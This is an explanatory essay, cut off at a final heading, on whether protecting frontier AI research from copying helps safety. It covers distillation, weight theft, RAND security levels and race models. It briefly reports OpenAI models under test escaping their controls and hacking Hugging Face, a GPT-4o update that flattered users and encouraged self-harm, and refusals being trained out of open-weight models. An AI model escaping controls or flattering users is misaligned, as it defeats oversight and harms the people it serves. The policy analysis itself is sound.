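# Would AI safety gain or lose if frontier AI research were harder to copy?

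## What appropriability means and how it could bear on AI safety

In economics, appropriability is the share of the returns from its own research that a firm can keep rather than lose to imitators. In artificial intelligence it matters most for frontier labs, the companies that build the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Their research is expensive, and other developers can pick up a good part of the results for much less. Some of these developers, called fast followers, reach similar capabilities some months later, partly by learning from the leaders. In 2026 their copying became a concern for the White House and Congress as well as a financial concern for the labs.

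How easily frontier research can be copied also bears on safety. Advanced models can help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and they do not always stay within the controls their developers set, so it matters who can build them and how carefully they do it. People who take these dangers seriously disagree on whether frontier research should be harder to copy or should spread more freely.

### Appropriability and spillovers

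The standard account of appropriability is the economist David Teece's *Capturing Value From Technological Innovation*, a revised version of his 1986 paper. Teece defines a regime of appropriability as the surrounding conditions that determine how much of the profit from an invention goes to the inventor. The two most important are how hard the technology is to imitate by its nature and how well the law protects it. The formula for Coca-Cola syrup has a tight regime. The simplex algorithm, a mathematical procedure for making the best use of limited resources, has a loose one because anyone who has read it can use it.

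Teece thought tight regimes were the exception. In 1973, the British firm EMI introduced the CAT scanner to the United States. Teece ranks it as the greatest advance in radiology since the X-ray, but EMI lost its market lead within six years and had left the business to later entrants by the eighth.

Somebody else usually gains what an inventor loses in this way. Economists call this gain a spillover, which is a benefit from one developer's research that reaches others who did not pay for it. OpenAI's release of o1 in 2024 is an example. It was the first reasoning model, meaning a model that writes out long intermediate text before it answers. Several other labs had reasoning models within months, and some used several times less computing power for training, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay from a research group that tracks AI progress.

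Ideas get out through gossip, through researchers who change jobs and through outsiders who reconstruct a method from public hints. Knowing that something is possible also helps rivals, because they then put more effort into it. This help is limited, though, because a rival that understood a new method on the day of its release would still need perhaps three months for a training run, and because the leaders also learn from the followers.

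Prices give a rough indication of how much of the value it creates a lab keeps. In May 2026 the most used Chinese model, MiniMax M2.5, cost $1.15 per million tokens of output (a token is a word or a piece of one), against $25 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, though the two models are not equally good. Silicon Continent's *Three theses on AI value capture* argues that such rivals limit what frontier labs can charge, so users keep most of the value. Opponents of copying object to the incentives it creates. Johnson (2026), in *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*, reports a sponsor's view that staying ahead is "incredibly expensive" for American companies and that copying rewards stealing over innovation.

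In *Old Moats for New Models*, Azoulay, Krieger and Nagaraj cautiously describe the appropriability regime in AI as tight, and they attribute this more to secrecy and craft knowledge than to patents. Much of the field's basic science is public. Google researchers described the transformer, the design behind modern language models, in a freely available 2017 paper, and the whole industry built on it. The finished models stay private, as does the practical knowledge of which training choices work, which seldom appears in textbooks. The three economists expected this protection to weaken as skilled staff became less scarce and changed employers.

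### What a lab can keep to itself, and how

A language model is a very large calculation that takes in text and works out which token is likely to come next. It passes signals through layers of simple units, and each connection between units multiplies the signal by a number called a weight. During training, the developer runs enormous amounts of text through the model, compares each prediction with the actual text, and adjusts the weights to reduce the error. The finished model is a file of these weights. OpenAI's GPT-3 had 175 billion of them.

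Helen Toner's *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (2026) put the file for a leading model at several terabytes, which is awkward but possible to smuggle out. Anyone who has the file can run and alter the model without the team, the months of research, or the tens or hundreds of millions of dollars that went into training it. Some developers give the file away, and models released this way, such as Meta's Llama 4 and DeepSeek's R1, are called open-weight models.

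Outputs are the answers a model sends back, including its reasoning traces (the intermediate text a reasoning model writes) where customers can see them. A lab cannot keep its outputs to itself and stay in business, because it sells them.

Methods are the knowledge of how to build the model, including its design, the order of training steps, and a great deal of practical know-how. Toner points out that such a secret may fit in a single sentence, and that researchers often take it with them when they move between companies. Thieves also target methods. In 2023 an attacker got into OpenAI's internal communication channels and took information of this kind.

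Safety techniques are methods that make models better behaved, easier to test or harder to misuse. They should be considered separately because the public may gain when a rival copies one.

Labs can protect all this by securing files against intruders and disloyal employees, publishing little, and binding staff to confidentiality. They can also use contracts to restrict what customers may do with a model's answers. OpenAI's terms forbid using its models' answers to develop competing models, as *Protecting Our Edge*, an analysis by the think tank CSIS, notes. Labs can also hide reasoning traces from customers and slow or block accounts that seem to be harvesting answers in bulk.

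Intellectual property law covers patents, copyright and trade secrets, but *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* (Sokhansanj, 2026) shows that it protects model outputs poorly. In American law an AI system cannot be an author, so a lab has no copyright in text that its model wrote unaided. Training on a model's answers does not by itself copy a patented implementation. Trade secret law protects commercially valuable information only while its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret, so it is a poor fit for ordinary answers, which anyone with an account can get. That leaves the lab's contract with its users, and perhaps computer fraud law if the copier used false identities to get around a block.

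Governments can also impose sanctions. IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks*, another think-tank paper, discusses two American instruments, the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act of 2022 and the Entity List, which names foreign organisations that American firms may supply only under restrictions. Zhou's *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (2026) reports that, as of October 2026, the United States had put no Chinese developer of open-weight models on the Entity List for copying.

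| Asset | Main protection | Weaker or later protection | Usual way out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Security | Trade secret law and sanctions, after a theft | Theft, leak or deliberate release |
| Outputs | Technical limits, contract terms | Intellectual property law (poor fit), sanctions (under discussion) | Ordinary sale to customers |
| Methods | Secrecy, security | Trade secret law, staff contracts, some patents | Staff moves, publication, hacking, reconstruction |
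| Safety techniques | Secrecy, where a lab chooses it | As for methods | Publication, staff moves |

### How distillation works

Distillation trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. The student gains some of the teacher's capabilities, so the teacher's outputs can partly substitute for its weights.

Suppose a developer wants its model to get better at repairing software. It writes many thousands of pieces of faulty code, by hand or with a program, and asks a stronger model to repair each one. It stores each request with the answer, and with the reasoning trace if it can get one, and discards the repairs that fail. It then trains its own model on these pairs, adjusting the weights until the model tends to respond to the same requests as the stronger model did. The developer can select which skills to copy through the requests it sends.

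Google researchers developed the original form of distillation in 2015 for image and speech recognition. The student typically learned from the probabilities the teacher gave to every possible answer. Customers of a commercial model rarely see these probabilities, so developers now mostly use the teacher's finished text. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, describes developers who also have a stronger model clean their training data or grade their own model's attempts, and who use the grades as the reward in further training.

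How well a student model learns from its teacher depends a good deal on the student's size. Epoch AI gives scores on AIME, a hard mathematics competition for American high schoolers, for several models that learned from DeepSeek-R1. DeepSeek-R1 itself scored 79.8%. A student with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6%, and one with 1.5 billion scored only 28.9%.

Most distillation is routine. Google, for example, uses it to make its cheaper Gemini Flash models from its larger ones. Adversarial distillation is done without permission from the teacher model's developer, usually at large scale and through disguised accounts, as in the campaigns that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI reported in 2026. Securing the weights does not prevent it, because the copier never accesses them.

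According to Toner, distillation is one part of a longer training process and can speed up or replace some stages, but it cannot steal a model wholesale. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) gives a technical reason to expect gaps in the copy's abilities. A student model that imitates good answers learns what to do when things go well. On a long task it will eventually make a mistake that the teacher's examples do not cover, and it has had little practice in recovering. Developers can provide that practice by letting the student learn from its own trial and error, but they then have to pay for their own research.

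### Why safeguards can come apart from capabilities

Safeguards are the measures that stop a model from helping with serious harm. Most are not part of the model itself, so copying the model does not copy them. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) describes the safeguards that frontier labs with closed models rely on: training that teaches the model to refuse, separate classifiers that screen content, and rules of use that the company enforces against customers. Only the training changes the model's weights. The other safeguards run on the lab's computers and depend on its staff.

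Labs combine these layers because each one sometimes fails. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, covered the practice in a November update. It cited tests in which sophisticated attackers still got past safeguards about half the time when given ten attempts.

Someone who has a model's weights can run it without the developer's filters and monitoring. The weights still contain the trained refusals, but further training on a modest set of examples can remove them. Casper and colleagues count thousands of open-weight text models that people have altered for this purpose. In distillation, a student model learns from answers collected from the original, and a collection of software repairs, for example, contains few refusals. For this reason, the Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation*, a brief from an industry body, warns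 that copiers may reproduce a model's core abilities without its safety measures.

The separation is only partial. A developer can filter dangerous material out of the training data, so that the model never learns it and there is no trained refusal for someone to remove. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding that filtering resists later tampering ten times more effectively than defences added after training, though it may also remove some useful knowledge.

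A developer also needs control over a model's weights to withdraw a flawed version. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, and outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI then restored the earlier version. It could not do this for gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that is downloaded more than three million times a month.

### Routes from appropriability to safety

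The most direct argument for protection is that it keeps dangerous capabilities away from careless developers. Bengio and colleagues observe that a thief with stolen weights would face none of the reputational, legal and commercial pressures that push frontier labs towards caution. CNAS extends the worry to states, citing the Chinese security services' use of DeepSeek's models. It also notes that once one Chinese developer has copied a capability, others can copy it from that developer. The argument holds only if the followers are less careful than the leaders and copying is a large part of how they keep up. Toner doubts that distillation, one form of copying, is the main factor.

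Protection from copying may also extend one developer's lead over the next. A lab that is six months ahead can spend two months on extra testing and still be first. *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (Hansen, 2026), an opinion piece, makes this argument for the United States as a whole. It cites a failure at a leading lab as the reason for wanting more time. In July 2026, OpenAI models under test got around their controls and hacked the company Hugging Face. The safety benefit depends on whether the leader spends the extra time on caution or on getting further ahead.

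However, if the first developer to reach a new capability could keep the profits for years, each lab would have a stronger reason to get there first and to skip whatever slows it down. Easy copying reduces the profits from being first, though it may also reduce research budgets. Economists have built formal models of races around this trade-off.

Another objection is that protection against copying entrenches a few firms, which would then make decisions about everyone's risk with little competition to restrain them. Sokhansanj warns that new legal rights over outputs would concentrate AI capabilities further, and notes that the labs themselves learned from open-source software, published research and other people's writing. But Azoulay and colleagues expect concentration even where knowledge leaks, because a few companies control the computing power, data and customer base that a newcomer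 would need, so it is less clear how much difference protection makes.

If a lab finds a better way to stop models from deceiving their users, the public gains most when every developer adopts it at once, and secrecy delays that. But a lab that expects rivals to get the result for free has less reason to fund the work. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that safety research is especially prone to this problem because its costs come early and do not fall when fewer people use the result, and the ideas it produces spread easily. The paper adds that exploratory safety research is probably already in short supply as a result.

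Secrecy can also keep outsiders from checking a lab's work. When DeepSeek released R1's weights, independent researchers could study a model close to the frontier, whereas a closed lab decides how much access to give. But a lab can keep secrets from rivals and still be open to scrutiny. Toner lists what governments and the public most need to see, including the results of tests for dangerous capabilities and a lab's reasons for thinking its precautions are sufficient, and finds little overlap with the secrets a competitor would want.

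## What models of a technology race say about secrecy and sharing

Protection from copying can give the leading developer time for caution (the lead effect), but it can also give every developer more reason to hurry (the prize effect). Formal models of races between AI developers give different results on secrecy and sharing, mainly because their assumptions differ about what rivals can see, what they stand to win and how careful they are.

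### A race in which caution costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c and chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest score, c − s, finishes first. The winner's system works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

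A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. At e = 0 a team does not care which team succeeds, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and µ. When µ is large, capability mostly decides the race, and a team gains little by skimping on safety.

Each team picks the safety level s that serves it best, given what the others do. In the first case, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team lowers s by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning instead of letting a rival win is worth s·e to it, so it gains s·e·ε/µ. But the team already had a 1/n chance of winning, and its system would now be more dangerous by ε if it won, so it loses ε/n. The gain and the loss balance at s = µ/(en), so teams take fewer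 precautions when there are more of them or when they dislike each other more.

If all teams know each other's capabilities and the best team leads the second by a gap Δ, the second team could overtake by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ, where s is the leader's safety. Winning that way would be worth about s − Δ to the second team, while letting the leader win would be worth s(1 − e). The two are equal at s = Δ/e, which is therefore the highest safety level the leader can choose without giving the second team a reason to overtake. In the intermediate case, each team knows only its own capability, x. In the table, k stands for en − e + 1, and safety never goes above 1.

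| What teams know | Winner's safety | Chance of disaster | n = 2, e = 1, µ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | µ/(en) | 1 − µ/(en) if µ < en, otherwise 0 | 0% |
| Their own capability | x/k | 1 − nµ/((n+1)k) if µ < k, otherwise k^n/((n+1)µ^n) | 33% |
| Everyone's capability | Δ/e | 1 − µ/((n+1)e) if µ < e, otherwise 1 − µ/((n+1)e) + (µ−e)^(n+1)/((n+1)eµ^n) | 42% |

With five teams instead of two, the same formulas give 60%, 67% and 67%.

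Knowledge raises the risk because a leader that sees a rival just behind it has to cut its precautions to stay ahead. In the two-team example, the leader takes full precautions only if it is ahead by at least 1, which happens one time in four. Teams that do not know where they stand cannot react to a close race. Ignorance is always the safest of the three cases. Public knowledge can be safer than private knowledge when µ and e are both low.

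The teams in this model know how capable each team is but cannot learn each other's methods, so the result is not in itself a reason to keep methods secret. In the formula s = Δ/e, s is the leader's safety, Δ is the gap between the leader and its rival, and e is the enmity between teams. Copying narrows the gap, so the leader takes fewer precautions, which is the lead effect. But if the losers can copy the winner and share in the gains, they lose less by coming second, so enmity falls too. Armstrong and colleagues list sharing technologies among the ways to reduce enmity. If copying halved both Δ and e, the leader's safety would stay the same.

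The model leaves out a lot. In it, teams choose their level of safety once and cannot respond when a rival slows down, every precaution reduces a team's speed, and the losers' systems do no harm.

### Different kinds of openness

In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), Bostrom judged openness about science and code, about capabilities, and about safety techniques separately, and came to a different view of each.

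Bostrom was most worried about sharing science and code. If everyone has the same algorithms, developers differ mainly in computing power and data, so more of them end up close to the frontier. Suppose a method for controlling an advanced AI takes six months to design and test once the rest of the system is finished. A developer with a comfortable lead could do this work, but one with rivals just behind it might lose its lead to someone less careful if it took the time. The more rivals there are, the more likely it is that at least one will go ahead without the safeguards. Close competition also rules out precautions that make a system less effective. Bostrom's example is a safe AI that runs a hundred times slower than an unsafe one.

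He thought openness about safety techniques seemed "unambiguously good", as long as it does not reveal too much else. Outsiders can contribute most to this kind of work. Developers get constant feedback on their system's capabilities, so they can more easily fool themselves about its safety. Outside researchers may also care more about safety as a public good.

Openness about capabilities means telling the world what AI systems can do and what their developers expect next, without explaining how to build them. Bostrom thought its effects were mixed. It helps governments and the public prepare, but in Armstrong and colleagues' model it makes the race more dangerous.

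Bostrom also recognised the prize effect, in which developers who expect to share in the benefits even if they lose have less reason to put speed before safety. A firm commitment to sharing could therefore make cooperation easier. Openness does little harm while dangerous systems are far off, because today's ideas will have spread anyway by the time it matters, so a lab might publish now and close up later. But a lab that keeps this option open has not firmly committed itself to sharing. Openness would also make it less likely that a small group monopolises advanced AI, which he found attractive, but it would leave more parties who have to coordinate. He tentatively judged closer competition to be a net harm from the standpoint of someone who mainly wants to avoid catastrophe.

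This argument shows that a lead makes a pause possible. It does not show that the leader would pause.

### Rivals that can watch each other

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) derives the leader's decision to slow down rather than assuming it. Two firms choose at every moment how fast to advance, from a standstill to full speed. A safety threshold, representing the state of safety research and institutions, advances at a fixed rate g, which is slower than full speed. There is no risk of disaster while both firms are below the threshold. Once the more capable firm is above it, a disaster could end both firms' profits, and this risk stays the same or grows as that firm moves further above the threshold. A firm's profit grows at a rate α with its own capability and shrinks at a rate β with its rival's.

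The outcome depends on how dangerous it is for technology to advance faster than safety, which Fudenberg and Koh express as a single number, the effective hazard.

- Below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms cannot sustain a safe pace, and both race.
- Between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, both racing and pacing are possible, depending on what each firm expects of the other.
- Above (1 − g)α, racing everywhere is no longer an equilibrium, while pacing is.

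When the firms pace, the one ahead stops or slows until safety or its rival catches up, so it may give up its whole lead. It accepts this only because it expects the rival to pace too once they are level. In one of the paper's examples, g is 1/2, α is 2 and β is 1, which puts the two cutoffs at 0.5 and 1, and the effective hazard is 0.9. Against a rival that will always race, a firm with a small lead earns 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit if it slows down for a while and 0.3448 if it races at once. So it races, although both firms would do better if they paced together.

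In Fudenberg and Koh's model, α is close to appropriability because it measures how much a firm gains from its own progress, though the model does not include copying. The upper cutoff rises with α, which is another form of the prize effect. If the danger above the threshold is constant, racing remains an equilibrium at higher levels of danger when firms keep more of the returns.

Fudenberg and Koh's result on secrecy conflicts with that of Armstrong and colleagues. Suppose a firm's new capabilities stay hidden until it releases them, after a lag L. A firm that secretly goes to full speed can then build a lead of L(1 − g) before its rival notices. At intermediate levels of danger, the firms can keep to a safe pace only if the lag is short enough. Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms may benefit from committing to reveal their internal progress, for example through an independent evaluator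 working inside the company.

The two models reach different results because the teams can do different things with what they learn. Armstrong's teams move once, so a leader that learns a rival is close can only cut its precautions. In the newer model, the firms keep watching each other, and each holds back partly because the other would notice and respond if it did not. Real labs release models every few months and react to one another, which is closer to the newer model. In both models, the information is about how far a rival has got. A lab could reveal its progress and still keep its methods secret. Racing may make labs less willing to reveal their progress. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that a race is likely to promote secrecy and so weaken public debate about the risks.

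### How much difference the prize makes

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, quantified the prize effect. His model covers the period between an AI that automates machine learning engineering and one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Three identical labs divide their computing power among capabilities research, safety research and serving customers. Safety knowledge builds up over time, so a slower lab reaches each level of capability better prepared, though it also spends longer exposed to the danger at that level. A catastrophe at any lab destroys what all three have at stake. Finishing earlier improves a lab's odds of winning a commercial prize, and a one-year lead multiplies its odds against a rival by 2.5.

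In the model, three racing labs put half their computing power into capability research and finish in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. If the industry set one pace for all three to maximise their joint returns, they would take 69 months and the chance of catastrophe would be 6%.

Gan explains the gap by how much one more month of delay must reduce danger before a lab accepts it. He measures danger as a cumulative hazard, the sum of the monthly risks over the whole period. A racing lab accepts the delay only if it lowers this sum by 0.083. Impatience for returns accounts for 0.0025 of that, and another 0.005 arises because each lab counts only a third of the danger it adds. The remaining 0.075 comes from the contest for the prize. An industry acting together would accept the delay for a reduction of 0.0025, since one of its members wins the prize however fast it moves.

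The chance of catastrophe in this model therefore depends heavily on the size of the prize. In the main case, the prize makes up half of what the labs' businesses are worth at the end, and the chance of catastrophe is 75%. That chance falls to 49% if the prize makes up a quarter and rises to 81% if it makes up three quarters. According to Quartz's summary of a January 2026 essay by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, the prize is so great that nobody inside the race can be trusted to slow it down.

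These figures depend heavily on Gan's assumptions. The 75% chance of catastrophe comes from a scenario by a forecasting group, the AI Futures Project. He set the strength of the contest so that labs would choose to spend half their computing power on research, which required a strong contest. When he started from a 25% chance of catastrophe instead, the contest's average share of the gap between racing and coordination fell from 65% to 44%.

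The most surprising result of Gan's model is that complete openness is much safer than secrecy. If every lab published its findings on capabilities at once, all three would work from the same frontier and none could get ahead, so the contest would disappear. Each lab's research would also move everyone's frontier, so each lab would have to weigh all of the danger it added. The labs would slow to the pace that a coordinated industry would choose.

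Bostrom expected openness to make the race closer and more dangerous. He and Gan differ on whether there is still a reward for being first once everyone has the same findings. In Gan's model there cannot be, because all labs arrive together. In Bostrom's account, developers still differ in computing power and data, and one of them can still win by adding the last missing idea. Copying in practice is slow and incomplete, so it probably shortens the lead but leaves some of that reward. Gan notes that delayed publication or private research would bring back part of the contest, and that he leaves out foreign rivals who would read the published findings. He also assumes that all labs are equally careful, so his model excludes the worry that copying gives dangerous capabilities to careless developers.

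Better safety research lowers risk in Gan's model, but labs respond by racing faster, which offsets part of the benefit. If safety research became 25% more productive, the risk would fall from 75% to 63% at an unchanged pace, but only to 66% once the labs sped up. Fudenberg and Koh found that faster progress on safety makes pacing easier to sustain, because a firm then gives up less growth by keeping level with the safety threshold. Neither result is a reason to withhold safety techniques, though Gan's suggests that sharing them will achieve less if nothing restrains the race.

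### What a lead buys

A companion paper, Gan's *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), models a single lab and a regulator instead of a race. The regulator may delay each new level of capability by at most 12 months. The limit represents the risk that a rival could overtake the lab during a longer delay, so it works like the length of a lead. The regulator can free computing power for safety research by slowing capability research, which uses up the lead, or by reducing service to customers, which does not.

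A lab can make catastrophe much less likely by serving customers less and doing more safety work. If customers give up 11.5% of the services they would have received during the period, and most of the extra safety work comes early, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 51%. The best rule Gan tested that also slows capability research lowers it by less than one further percentage point, so in this case the lab barely needs its lead. That result depends on how the lab divides its computing power. Once capability research takes more than about 64%, slowing that research becomes a better way to make room for safety work than cutting service. A lead would then be more useful, and this may matter in practice, since at least 73% of computing costs in one frontier lab's accounts for 2026 are for something other than serving paying customers.

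Some precautions may delay developers very little. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that concrete safety demands would affect that race by perhaps 1–2%. If this is right, developers can take ordinary precautions even with a small lead. A larger lead would then matter for safety mainly in cases like Bostrom's, where the essential safety work takes months and cannot begin until the system is nearly finished.

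### Whether leaders use a lead for safety

There is little evidence that leaders use a lead to be more cautious. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) analysed the choices of 338 people who played a simplified race in pairs. In each round, a safe choice moved a player forward 1 step. An unsafe choice moved the player 1.5 steps and paid more, but raised that player's own risk of a setback if they won or tied. Players who were ahead tended to choose the unsafe option less often, and players who had fallen behind chose it more often.

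This is weak evidence for the lead effect. The researchers looked for the pattern only after the data had failed to support the hypotheses they registered in advance. In the full analysis, the effect of being ahead was statistically significant only when they controlled for each player's first choice (p = 0.048, versus 0.113 without that control). That result applied to players in pairs where both had just played safe. For a player who had just taken a risk against a safe opponent, the estimate was slightly in the opposite direction, so someone who got ahead by taking risks may not stop once in front. The best-supported finding was that players took more risks after their opponent had done so. The players also risked only their own winnings, whereas a careless lab endangers others too.

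Anthropic offers a real case, though it is hard to interpret. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that the company's earlier safety policy committed it to pause development and deployment if it could not put the required protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. In February, Anthropic (2026) released a new version of the policy without that commitment. According to Firstpost, the company blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. In the new policy, Anthropic argues that if one careful developer paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" (quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*).

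Taken at face value, this explanation means that close rivals made a lab less willing to pause, as Bostrom feared. But we would expect the same explanation from a company that preferred not to pause, and it is weak evidence of what the lab would do with a long lead. In a piece on AI leadership in 2028, Anthropic argues that action against distillation and the evasion of export controls might secure the United States a lead of 12 to 24 months. The piece mentions one safety benefit, that such a lead would strengthen efforts to talk to Chinese experts about AI safety and governance, but it does not promise to slow down.

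A leader might slow down more readily if its rivals did too. Fudenberg and Koh report that Amodei called in September 2026 for slower capabilities development so that safety research could catch up, and that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind soon voiced support. In Gan's model of the race, if one of the three labs cuts its research to the coordinated level on its own, the other two cut theirs only part of the way, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. That drop is about a quarter of what a rule for all three would achieve.

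Helping a careless follower could also sometimes make the outcome safer. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) models government subsidies to competing developers who differ in how much they fear a disaster. For many parameter values, subsidising the less careful developer is better, because the careful one will not cut its precautions much to keep up. Easy copying resembles a subsidy to followers, so the same argument could apply. The result can reverse when one developer is much more careful than the rest, depending on how the risks from different developers combine.

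### A worked example

A simple formula puts the main quantities together. Suppose that one AI system turns out to be decisive, in the sense that its safety determines whether there is a disaster. Let q be the chance that this system belongs to a follower, a the risk of an accident if it belongs to the leader, and b the risk if it belongs to a follower. Then

Expected risk = (1 − q)·a + q·b

All the figures below are invented. They illustrate the reasoning and do not estimate anything.

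| Case | q | a | b | Expected risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free copying | 0.6 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.068 |
| Protection, safety techniques withheld | 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.16 | 0.048 |
| Protection, safety techniques shared | 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.036 |
| Protection, safety techniques withheld, careless leader | 0.2 | 0.06 | 0.16 | 0.080 |

When followers can copy freely, they often catch up, but they also pick up the leader's safety techniques. Protecting research from copying makes a follower less likely to build the decisive system. If it also keeps safety techniques from followers, their systems become more dangerous, which offsets some of the benefit. Protection works best when the leader guards its capabilities and shares its safety techniques.

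In the last case, the prize effect has made the leader careless, and protection is worse than free copying. If the leader withholds its safety techniques, protection is worse whenever the leader's own risk exceeds 0.045. If the careless leader shared them, the total risk would be 0.068, the same as with free copying.

Protection can also fail because followers find other ways to catch up. Suppose the leader stays careful and withholds its safety techniques, but q falls only to 0.4. The expected risk is then 0.076, again higher than with free copying. With these figures, this kind of protection helps only if it brings q below about 0.34.

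The formula treats q, a and b as separate numbers, although in the race models they affect one another. A longer lead can lower a, while a larger prize can raise it, and shared safety techniques may tempt everyone to go faster. The formula also leaves out time, so it misses the benefit of a slower race that allows more years for safety research. It covers only one system, although several might each cause a disaster, and only accidents, not the misuse of a system that works as intended. It also ignores the concentration of power in a few firms and the harm to people when useful technology reaches them later or at a higher price.

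## Guarding model weights against theft

In the worked example, protection did the most good when the leader guarded its capabilities and shared its safety techniques. Securing the weights comes closest to that arrangement, because a lab can publish a safety technique without giving away the model.

### What a thief gets

Someone who steals a model's weights has the whole model, whereas a developer that distils it must pay for a new training run and reproduces only some of its skills. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the research institute RAND, lists only two other things the thief would need: the model's design, which the weights themselves may reveal, and the computing power to run it. RAND put the cost of running a leading model at less than half a cent per thousand tokens. GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million to train, and at RAND's rate a thief could generate more than 15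 trillion tokens before spending that much.

The thief also escapes the lab's filters and monitoring, and can train the model to stop refusing requests, as Casper and colleagues described. The lab can block a customer who harvests answers to train another model, but it cannot take back stolen weights. A thief can also train other models on the stolen model's outputs, with no limit on requests and with access to the probabilities and reasoning traces that labs often hide from customers.

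A stolen model becomes outdated, since the lab will probably have a better one within months and the thief may not know how to build it. This matters more in a commercial race than for misuse, because a model that can help someone make a biological weapon can still do so after its successor comes out. The most valuable targets may be models that labs have not released. AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* points out that these are the first to develop dangerous skills in cyberattack and weapon design, and that they increasingly do the research behind the next generation. A thief who had one might therefore keep up with the lab for longer.

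### RAND's security levels

RAND interviewed 32 experts, including security staff from frontier labs and government. It identified 38 ways to steal a model's weights, including tricking an employee, bribery and armed break-in, and estimated which kinds of attacker could carry out each. It then defined five security levels, each by the strongest attacker a lab at that level should be able to withstand.

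| Level | Attackers it should withstand | What it asks of a lab |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and attacks aimed at nobody in particular | Ordinary commercial security products |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Industry best practice, applied everywhere |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Few people with access, and two independent layers of defence |
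| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading intelligence agencies | Critical protections built into hardware, and four layers |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weights on a fully isolated network except when serving customers, and eight layers |

The biggest step between RAND's security levels is from SL3 to SL4, where the attackers become states. SL4 attackers can carry out more than a hundred operations a year, and SL5 covers the few that the most capable states prioritize. The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed deeply about the highest levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop anybody, and others thought that no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation. RAND concluded in 2024 that SL5 was "currently not possible" and that labs would probably need help from national security agencies to reach it.

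Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, is unusually specific about the company's security. Anthropic aims to protect its ASL-3 models, which included its most capable ones at the time, against most attackers who do not work for a state. ASL-3 is a tier on Anthropic's own scale and is not equivalent to RAND's SL3. The company limits how fast data can leave sensitive systems, for example, and requires a second employee to approve access to the weights. Its target excludes state programmes that specifically target Anthropic, about ten other groups with state-level resources, and sophisticated insiders. The company writes that defending against sophisticated insiders and states would take security investments "beyond what we've currently achieved". Its target roughly matches RAND's SL3, except that it does not cover the most dangerous insiders.

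Other labs' security levels are harder to determine. In *Security*, a talk on data centres and model weights published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker noted that labs do not publicly state their RAND level. The speaker estimated that most were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3, with perhaps some SL4 work at the most advanced labs. This is one person's guess, but it is consistent with Anthropic's account.

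Labs have begun to plan for stronger security. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), developed with frontier labs and government partners, starts with the requirements that take years to meet, such as new buildings and hardware. It warns that work must begin now for SL5 to be an option by 2028 or 2029. Until then, a leading state that made stealing one lab's weights a top priority would probably have a good chance of succeeding.

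### What thieves have taken so far

The best-documented thefts from AI companies did not involve model weights. In 2023, an intruder took information about OpenAI's methods but did not reach the systems where the company builds and stores its models, according to a 2024 *New York Times* report.

Linwei Ding took large volumes of confidential files while working at Google in 2022 and 2023. In January 2026 he became the first person convicted on AI-related charges under the Economic Espionage Act, according to Toner. Much of what he took concerned Google's AI chips, and Toner classes the case as a theft of hardware secrets, not of a model. In April 2026, hackers took four terabytes of data, but not a lab's finished weights, from Mercor, which supplies training data to leading American labs. Toner thinks much of the data could help train advanced models.

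Model weights have leaked before, but by simpler means. RAND counts at least one leak, and arguably two, of a model that was among the most capable of its time. In 2023, Meta's LLaMA appeared online after the company had shared it with approved researchers, and in early 2024 the French company Mistral confirmed that one of its models had leaked. Nobody could recall the files once they were online.

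This record is only modestly reassuring. Many national security experts told RAND that the public never hears of the vast majority of the most serious state operations, and such intruders usually stay hidden for years. The known thefts also show that a rival can gain a lot without stealing the weights. A well-funded rival with stolen methods and training data may be able to build a comparable model itself, while a criminal or terrorist group could not because it has no means of training one. Weight security therefore does more to stop misuse by small groups than to preserve a lead over another large developer.

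### Why weight security has wide support

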